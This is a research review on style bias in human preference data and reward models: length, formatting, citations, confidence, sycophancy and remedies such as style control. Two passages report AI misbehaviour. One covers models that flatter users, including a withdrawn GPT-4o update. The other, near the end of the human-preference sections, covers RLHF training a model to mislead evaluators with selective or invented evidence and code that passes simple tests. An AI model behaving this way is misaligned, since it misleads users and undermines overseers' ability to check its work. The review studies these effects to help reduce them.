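Models are easy to recognise from their text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a classifier that identified which of five chat models wrote an answer with 97.1% accuracy. A version built on GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model, still reached 92.1%. For four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%, and it fell only to 93.0% when the prompts asked for one short paragraph and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. Models from the same family are harder to tell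 apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Current models can recognise some sources without special training. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories and articles generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, the models they tested were right at most 35% of the time. Recognition also gets harder when the subject area and model version are both new. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) report 74% accuracy for their method under those conditions.

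A reward model may be able to recognise a language model's style without using it to score answers, so Fein and colleagues looked for signs that reward models rely on style. They measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. Across ten language models, the average correlation was about 0.1 in absolute value for each of five reward models, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual language models. Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by style, but a reward model that scored only quality would also produce a correlation if one language model's typical answers were better.

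Fixed pairings, in which the chosen answer always comes from one source and the rejected answer from another, tie style to quality most tightly. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of building pairs for DPO. One always marked GPT-4o's answer as chosen and the trained model's own answer as rejected. The other took both answers from the trained model and ranked them with a reward model. With GPT-4o's answers, a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected by a wide margin, and the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With only the model's own answers, the loss fell slowly. The fast drop suggests that the model found an easy way to tell the sources apart, as He and colleagues suspected when their fixed pairings did badly.

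### Answers at different temperatures

Changing the sampling settings leaves much weaker traces in the answers than changing the model. Sun and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell apart answers that one Llama model produced with greedy decoding, plain sampling, top-k and top-p. For any two methods, it was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it had to distinguish five temperatures from 0 to 1, it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That is still almost twice the chance rate, so a large dataset could contain a usable cue.

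Changing the temperature within this range also makes a model's text only slightly harder to identify. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), variety of vocabulary remained the most informative feature for classifying text at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and accuracy fell only modestly.

Extreme settings are riskier because they change style and quality together. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that even a mild penalty on repetition raised one measure of vocabulary variety to over four times the human level. At a temperature of 2, most of the models tested in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) gave incoherent answers. If developers pair answers sampled at moderate temperatures with answers sampled at very high ones, the rare words and the mistakes will appear in the same answers. A reward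 model could then learn to score unusual wording lower, even in a poem where it belongs.

Generating both answers in a pair with the same model at the same temperature removes any systematic difference between them, but the model's style can still vary with its accuracy. For example, it might write numbered steps when it works through a sum and a single line when it guesses. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can amplify a trait that tends to appear in a model's better answers.

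### Answers under different instructions

One model can serve as both S and W if it is given different system prompts. An instruction to work through a problem in numbered steps will certainly produce more lists, and may also make the arithmetic more reliable. An instruction to reply in one sentence may produce fewer lists and less reliable arithmetic. If so, annotators who care only about the result will choose answers with lists more often.

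The tie is complete when the instruction also supplies the label, as in *RLCD*, and looser when people choose the better answer.

Instructions can also make the answers vary in content. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the paired answers differ, from those its labels express. To find what varies, the researchers trained a network to represent the difference between two answers with a few features, then used a language model to describe those features in words.

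PRISM's separately sampled answers differed more in style, tone and whether the model refused, while the jointly written answers in Community Alignment differed more in subject matter and had a fairly consistent style. A model can therefore learn less about style from Community Alignment's labels, although particular values may still come with a particular tone. Movva and colleagues also note that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

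### Human text against model text

Some datasets pair a person's answer with a model's, and the two are easy to tell apart here too. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and compared the continuations with the originals. In English, most models' continuations were more informational and less personal than the originals, though some models matched the originals closely.

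The style that the labels favour depends on who wrote the better answers. A reward model can learn to prefer text that sounds human if skilled writers' answers were compared with a weak model's, or text that sounds like AI if hurried contractors' answers were compared with a strong model's. A developer who mixes old and new datasets may therefore combine labels that favour opposite styles, even if every annotator judged only quality.

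### An audit of emotion descriptions

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well style alone could predict human choices in a dataset called EmoPrefer. Its annotators watch a video clip, read two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and pick the more accurate one. The newer release has 2,096 pairs, each labelled by one person. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always came from different systems. The researchers excluded 471 ties, leaving 1,625 pairs.

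A simple classifier could identify which system wrote a description from its words 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always picking the description from the system with the higher win rate matched 66% of the labels. The researchers compared predictors given only each description's length and source with judges built on 7-billion-parameter models. The scores below are a weighted average of accuracy measures for the two possible choices, and guessing scores about 50. The last column covers pairs in which the person chose the description from the system with the lower win rate.

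| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs that contradict the win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and source | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge that reads the descriptions | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge that also gets video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Text reward model, style removed | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
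| Video reward model, style removed | 46.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |

The judges did no better than a rule that used none of the words in the descriptions, and access to the video brought no detectable gain. For the last two rows, the researchers trained reward models whose content score could not follow length or the sources' win rates, and almost no signal remained. The 58.4 in the last column is no exception, because that model had started to favor sources that usually lose.

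These results don't show that the annotators judged style. In the example of S and W, always picking the list matches 65% of labels, even though the annotators judge only correctness. The systems that won most often may have described emotions better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that removing style may also have removed real signs of quality.

The example also suggests why the near-chance scores still matter. A reward model that detects correctness perfectly would still predict 75% of the choices between S and W after each source's average score is subtracted from the scores of its answers, because it could distinguish S's good answers from S's bad ones. The reward models in the audit apparently could not do this for emotion descriptions. Perhaps the labels contain little information beyond the source, or models of this size cannot check a description against a face and a voice. In either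 case, a reward model trained on these pairs would mostly learn to recognize which system wrote the text.

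## How annotators come to reward style

Many annotators take style into account, though a dataset can tie style to quality even when they don't. Two people may give the same label, preferring the friendly oven answer that gives 191 °C, for different reasons. One enjoys the friendly tone and the neat steps and doesn't much mind about the temperature. The other cares only about the temperature but doesn't have time to do the sum, so they assume that an answer that shows its working is probably right.

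The second annotator's habit is often sensible, because neat formatting is evidence of a correct answer when better answers tend to be neatly formatted. The habit stops working once a model has learned in training to format all its answers neatly, including the wrong ones.

The right remedy depends on why annotators reward style. More time and better tools should help annotators who can't check an answer, but they won't change what people enjoy reading, and that enjoyment may be a legitimate part of what they want.

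### Telling the two causes apart

Rewriting an answer in a different style shows whether style affects people's choices, but not why. Three other changes to the task should affect the two kinds of annotator differently.

| Change to the task | If annotators like the style | If they take it as a sign of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give them more time or tools for checking | Style matters as much as before | Style matters less |
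| Tell them that both answers are correct | Style matters as much as before | Style hardly matters |
| Ask only which answer contains an error | Style hardly matters | Style still matters |

An annotator's general impression of an answer can affect how they judge its facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong prompt and told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but didn't make their statements false. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them, perhaps because they had already decided that the answers were bad.

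Most research uses none of these tests and looks for correlations in existing labels instead.

### Length

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their models had learned to write longer summaries of Reddit posts than people did. To measure how much the extra length helped, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted each human choice from the sources of the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. This correction lowered their models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over one of the same size trained only by imitation.

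This correction may remove too much, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Annotators rated the first three sentences of news articles 6.23 out of 7 on average, and human-written summaries 5.54. The three-sentence openings were about 50% longer, and longer summaries scored higher on coverage. When the scores were adjusted to equal length, the openings still averaged 5.68.

Extra length seems to raise ratings less once a text is already long. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.87 points for the larger model's news summaries, which averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points for the human-written ones, which averaged 314. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem.

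*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) shows how a weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in a reward model. One dataset in the study, WebGPT, contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. People chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But when a reward model trained on these labels scored eight answers to the same prompt, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 2% as much as it did overall.

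Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. AI judges made these comparisons, and the researchers warn that such judges may favour length themselves.

The reward model probably relied on length because little else in the labels was easy to learn. It predicted only 61.5% of the human choices, and when it was confident, whether right or wrong, it mostly favoured the longer answer. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

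*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 49,865 comparisons from the public website Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. This difference could reflect a general preference for length, but the two answers usually come from different models. If the better models also write more, longer answers will win more often even if voters don't care about length.

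Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the two much better. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions written by 23 models. Their regression controlled for each model's quality and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. They ran a similar analysis on 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA, and had four AI judges label both sets. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its length advantage grows by one standard deviation.

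| Judge | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | −1.2 | +21.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +11.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 | +9.4 | +5.9 |
| Skywork critic | 0.0 | No reliable effect |

People on SciArena had at most a small preference for longer answers (the 95% confidence interval for the effect of length runs from −3.4 to +1.0). They apparently wanted more information, since they favoured answers with more content that the other answer lacked, by 4.2 points per standard deviation. Three of the four AI judges favoured length as well as content, and telling them to ignore length changed no more than about 3% of their decisions. The exception, Skywork, is the only one of the four trained specifically to judge answers.

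The large effect of length on human preferences in ResearchQA is harder to interpret because every pair compares the same two models, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the regression would attribute its wins to length. Even so, the two results together show that people don't simply prefer longer answers. The SciArena judges were researchers who could open the cited sources, so they had less need than a hurried crowdworker to treat length as a sign of quality. That fits the second explanation, but nobody tested it by varying the judges' expertise or access to sources.

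### Citations

Hou and colleagues were mainly interested in citations, which can be a sign of careful work or mere decoration. They measured how widely an answer spreads its citations with the Shannon index:

diversity = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and one that cites four papers once each scores 2.

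On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation advantage in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. The corresponding effects on ResearchQA were +11.7 and −6.5 points. So people preferred answers with more varied sources and fewer citations. If they had simply taken citations as a sign of authority, more citations should have helped.

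ResearchQA's annotators also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. None of the AI judges reliably did so. People may have caught this fault because checking a list is quick. All these figures are correlations, and repeated citations may tend to appear in answers that are weaker for other reasons.

### Formatting

The evidence that people like lists and bold text is weaker than often assumed. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were more common in the answers that Arena voters preferred. The published differences are modest, though. Exclamation marks, for example, appeared in 18.5% of preferred answers and 15.8% of the others. As with length, these figures don't separate the effect of a feature from the other qualities of the models that use it most.

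The paper includes a controlled test, but it used AI judges and reward models instead of people. For each feature, the researchers took 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with a list 76% and the version with emojis 87%. Arena voters showed no preference for emojis, so these percentages are a poor guide to human preferences.

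A slight human preference could still have large effects. The researchers trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer with a list, and it preferred lists in 51% of the test pairs. They then added a few hundred pairs, 0.7% of the data, in which the answer with a list always won and nothing else differed. This raised the figure to 77.5%. Adding the same share of such pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs gave a far cleaner signal than ordinary human labels do.

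Later work suggests that readers outside annotation projects don't especially reward a display of thoroughness. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, ranking each answer by its votes against others to the same question. Popular answers stood out for emotional appeal and memorable expression, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. When language models tried to write more popular answers, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification.

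Forum votes differ from preference labels because they depend on how many people saw an answer and when, and readers may vote for a joke that they would not want from an assistant. An annotator who has to defend a choice may also value visible reasoning more than someone scrolling through a forum. Still, the result counts against the idea that people everywhere like answers that explain their reasoning.

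### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that style can hide mistakes. They collected 1,500 answers from five models asked to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to be authoritative and persuasive, as if the model knew the subject well, or to be cautious and uncertain. Other hidden instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

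| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about one in eleven faulty answers when the tone was assertive and more than half when it was cautious. The researchers' figures are rough because each comes from 60 answers or fewer, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The crowdworkers' figures cover several times as many answers. The crowdworkers marked errors least often in the assertive answers, although these had at least as many errors as the rest. Complex language had no comparable effect.

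Most crowdworkers can't have checked much, although the instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google. The researchers paid them £0.60 per pair, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. The question was about facts, so a liking for confident prose shouldn't have affected the marks directly. It may have affected them indirectly, because more assertive answers also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, and a good impression can make errors seem less likely.

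In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, a different group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. A refusal lowered the score most, and a marked factual error lowered it much less. One possible explanation is that people care little about facts. Another is that crowdworkers miss most errors, so many answers recorded as accurate are wrong too, which makes accuracy look less important than it is.

### Agreement with the user

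Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from all 23 features. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

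For their second experiment, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model write two answers to each, one that explained the mistake and one that argued persuasively for it. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Neither answer flattered the crowdworkers, because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment did not test whether people like being agreed with, though it is often read that way. The crowdworkers also had no internet access, so their mistakes show how hard it is to recognise a convincing falsehood without checking.

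The 2023 analysis also treated all agreement the same, although agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta corrected this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In 92% of a test sample, the grader and the majority of three researchers gave the same verdict on whether the answer's agreement was inappropriate. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

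| Dataset | Chosen answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Chosen answer agrees less | More agreeable answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Annotators weakly prefer agreeable answers, and much of this preference is justified. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of about 14 points in the Arena and Anthropic datasets and 4 in Community Alignment. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

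Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how each project collected its labels may explain this. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions and can pick the one they like. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may enjoy hearing that they were right. The researchers also point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to agree in general, even if every annotator rewarded agreement for good reasons.

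In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after release because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believed the new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Small-scale tests with users had looked positive, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

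This fits the idea that people like agreement, since the people being flattered gave the ratings. But OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a test of the ratings alone. Users also give thumbs ratings to one answer at a time, so the episode is weak evidence about paid annotators who compare two answers.

The prompt, as well as the labels, can lead a model to agree with the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models, with no further training.

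### Familiar wording

People may also favour text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and blames it for part of the sameness of trained models' answers. The paper draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they more readily believe text that is easy to read. The bias could therefore work through either cause. The paper represents it by adding a term to an answer's score:

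score = true quality + α log(probability under the reference model)

The reference model stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. With the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(probability under the reference model)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor separates them. When α equals β, training squares their probabilities, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This is like lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that the change applies to whole answers and becomes part of the model.

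To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Annotators had given both answers in each pair the same mark for correctness, but they tended to give a higher mark for helpfulness to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimates of α with two base models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and base models also assign low probability to clumsy or confusing sentences, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

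### When training makes errors harder to notice

If annotators accept some wrong answers because they look right, training on their choices may produce more answers of that kind. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

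The participants had to judge whether answers were correct, not which they preferred, so the result suggests that correctness was hard to check. The problem also involved more than style. The trained model sometimes supported wrong answers about a passage with selective or invented evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person was likely to try. Even if such answers were rewritten in a plain, cautious tone, the false evidence would remain, and a hurried annotator might still believe it.

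## Separating style from quality

A dataset can favour a style because the better answers happen to share it, because annotators like it, or because annotators take it as a sign of quality. Few remedies address all three causes. Developers can intervene before annotators see any answers, while annotators compare them, or after the labels are collected.

### Every model in every style

Developers can break the link between style and model by having every model write in every style. In the example of S and W, the more accurate model, S, wrote all the lists, and lists won 65% of pairs. If a coin toss decides which model writes the list, lists win 65% of the pairs in which S wrote them and 35% of those in which W did. That averages to 50%, so the format no longer helps a reward model predict the label.

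Annotators can still favor lists, but developers can now detect this preference. If annotators pick the list whenever both answers are equally correct, lists win 90% of the pairs in which S wrote them and 60% of those in which W did. The average is 75%, whereas it would be 50% if annotators had no preference for lists. Under the original pairing, in which S wrote all the lists, developers would see only the 90% and couldn't tell how much of it was due to S's accuracy.

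The design assumes that an instruction about one style changes nothing else. An instruction to use numbered steps may also improve a model's arithmetic, and *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that prompting for one feature of style changes others too. Developers could instead let each model answer freely and then use a single model to rewrite every answer as both a list and prose. That model's style would appear in both versions, and someone would still have to check that the rewriting had not dropped or changed any facts.

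Four style features that can each be present or absent give 16 possible versions of every answer. Assigning one version to each answer at random takes much less work than producing all 16, and on average it still removes the correlation between style and quality.

### Matching answers on length

Developers can also pair only answers of similar length. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, did this for a dataset without human labels. They scored each answer by how much more probable it was under a well-trained model than under a weaker one from the same family. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer. They drew the rejected answer at random from the others that passed a length threshold.

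They used the threshold in every run, so its effect can't be isolated, but it didn't reliably keep answers short. On AlpacaEval 2.0, answers were 6% longer than the starting model's after training with the basic score, and 50% longer after training with a score that included safety instructions. The model with the longer answers won 44.7% of comparisons before the correction for length and 30.0% after.

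One likely reason is that pairs of equally long answers contain no information about length, so a model can't learn from them to ignore it. The model can also learn habits from these pairs, such as adding caveats, that make its answers longer.

Matching the answers in each pair by length stops length from influencing the labels, whether through the choice of answers or through annotators' preferences, but the answers can still differ in formatting and tone. It also leaves out many pairs in which the better answer needed to be longer.

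### Changing as little as possible

A stricter approach starts from one answer and changes only what should make it better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo lightly revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one.

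The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same prompts. The table shows how many tokens the two answers in a pair shared and how much training raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. Each gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Shared tokens | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best training method |
|---|---|---|---|
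| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's original (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked | 18% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.0 | 2.5 |

The comparison between the first and last rows is the most informative, because GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen answer in both. DPO made Llama worse when GPT-4 Turbo wrote that answer from scratch, which supports the idea that irrelevant differences within a pair do harm.

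The evidence for CLAIR over ordinary on-policy pairs is weaker. CLAIR's best result depended on a new training method that separately raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while DPO controls only the difference between them. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than ranked pairs of Llama's own answers. On a later version of the test, the best gains were 6.0 points for CLAIR and 5.4 for the ranked pairs.

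CLAIR's revisions also change style. In a published example, Llama had counted two Paris restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on that pair learns to favour both the correction and the added remark. DPO on CLAIR pairs lengthened answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for the ranked Llama pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to lengthen the answer.

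Lightly revising an answer removes most accidental differences between the two versions, but the chosen version always contains GPT-4 Turbo's wording, so style still correlates with the source. Developers could avoid this by having the reviser make some answers worse and letting annotators pick the better version without knowing which is the original. Annotators' tastes would then matter only where the two versions differ in style.

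### Asking about correctness separately

Developers can ask labelers separately which answer is more correct and which is more pleasant to read. Developers can then train a reward model on each set of labels and decide how much weight to give style.

Asking separate questions about style and correctness should help with annotators who simply like a style, but not with those who take it as a sign of quality, because they will mark the neat answer as correct. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors in assertive answers, even though they were asked specifically about facts. A separate correctness label can even be more misleading than an overall choice, since developers are likely to trust it more. To test whether separate questions improve labels, a project could give two groups the same pairs, including some whose correct answers are known, and ask one group for an overall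 choice and the other for separate judgments of style and correctness.

### Instructions and tools for checking

Developers can also tell annotators to ignore length and formatting, though the evidence from AI judges is not promising. Hou and colleagues found that telling AI judges to ignore length hardly changed their decisions. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding changed up to 16% of their decisions, though not necessarily for the better.

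People may follow such an instruction more closely than models do, but Hou and colleagues didn't test this. HelpSteer3-Preference offers a hint that training affects human labels. Two companies supplied its annotators. One company's annotators mostly recorded clear preferences, while the other's, who judged the multilingual prompts, more often rated the two answers as close. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The difference is in how strongly annotators preferred an answer, so it doesn't show whether training changes which answer they choose.

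Fact-checking tools should help annotators who judge quality by style. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the web and banned them from using language models, but the same rules applied to everyone, so the effect of searching is unknown. The DxHF experiment comes closest to a controlled test. It found a small gain but excluded pairs that differed much in length.

Hou and colleagues recommend written criteria for citations, along with reading aids that bring up the relevant passages of a source, but they tested neither. Their data suggest that access to sources isn't enough. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise could open the cited papers, yet longer answers still had a large advantage. That advantage may have been due to which of the two models wrote the answers rather than their length. It's also possible that the annotators didn't open the papers.

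Hou and colleagues also propose testing changes like these by running the same regression on labels collected before and after a new instruction. If the instruction works, the effect of length should shrink while the effect of content stays about the same.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Once people have voted, developers can estimate how much style contributed and subtract it. The best-known example is the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Its operators described the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each language model a strength β. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style between the two answers:

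P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a difference in one feature, and its coefficient γ shows how strongly that feature predicts votes. LMSYS measures four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the total for both answers, then rescales the result:

z = rescaled (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

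A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

In an invented example, people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from models A and B. For simplicity, z is 1 if A's answer is longer and −1 if B's is.

| Longer answer | Pairs | A wins | Log of A's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 146 (73%) | 0.99 |
| B | 800 | 360 (45%) | −0.20 |
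| All pairs | 1,000 | 506 (51%) | 0.02 |

The two models look equally strong without the length term. When it is included, the first row gives β(A) − β(B) + γ = 0.99 and the second gives β(A) − β(B) − γ = −0.20. Half the sum of these equations gives a strength gap of 0.40, and half their difference gives γ = 0.60. If both answers were equally long, A's expected win rate would be σ(0.40), or 60%.

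The calculation needs both rows. If B's answer were always longer, the data would determine only the difference between the strength gap and γ, and we couldn't tell a strong but terse A from a weaker A whose readers don't care about length. A leaderboard avoids this problem by estimating γ from all its models together, assuming that length has the same effect for each of them.

In the 2024 Arena data, the coefficient for length was 0.249, while the coefficient for each formatting feature was about 0.03 or less. If the rescaling gives length differences a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, since longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for style changed some models' ranks substantially.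 Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and the time each answer takes to load. In its data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with some votes ending in a tie. Slower answers also did better. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

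Arena later tried adding emojis and tone to the style features it controls for. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for emojis and tone lowered Grok-3 on the leaderboard and raised Claude 3.7, whose answers are more restrained.

A measured style feature can predict votes because people like it, because they take it as a sign of quality, or because it comes with better answers. Style control adjusts for the feature in all three cases, but its weakness is that the regression doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't adjust for features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone that hides an error.

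### Reward models with two outputs

Style control gives one strength per language model, but training needs a score for each answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build a similar adjustment into the reward model. Its last layer produces two numbers instead of one, a quality score and a length score. Training uses their sum to predict human choices, with extra penalties to keep the two apart:

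loss = −log σ(sum for chosen − sum for rejected) + |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length) + |w(quality) · w(length)|

Here corr is the correlation across the answers in a training batch, calculated separately for chosen and rejected answers and then summed. The second term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and the third makes the length score follow length closely. The vectors w are the weights that produce the two scores, and the last term pushes them closer to perpendicular so that the scores draw on different features of the text. The researchers also fix the size of the weights, because the network could otherwise satisfy the penalties by setting the quality weights to zero. After training, they discard the length score and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

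A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset produced a quality score whose correlation with answer length was close to zero on new pairs. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two outputs, quality score only | 82.4% | 45.4% |

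The remaining difference is surprisingly large for a score that hardly correlates with length. When people chose the shorter answer, the quality score was still less accurate than guessing. This may be because the correlation is measured across answers to different prompts, while accuracy depends on comparing two answers to the same prompt. A score can be unrelated to length across a batch and still be higher for the longer answer in most pairs. The score may also reflect content that longer answers actually contain.

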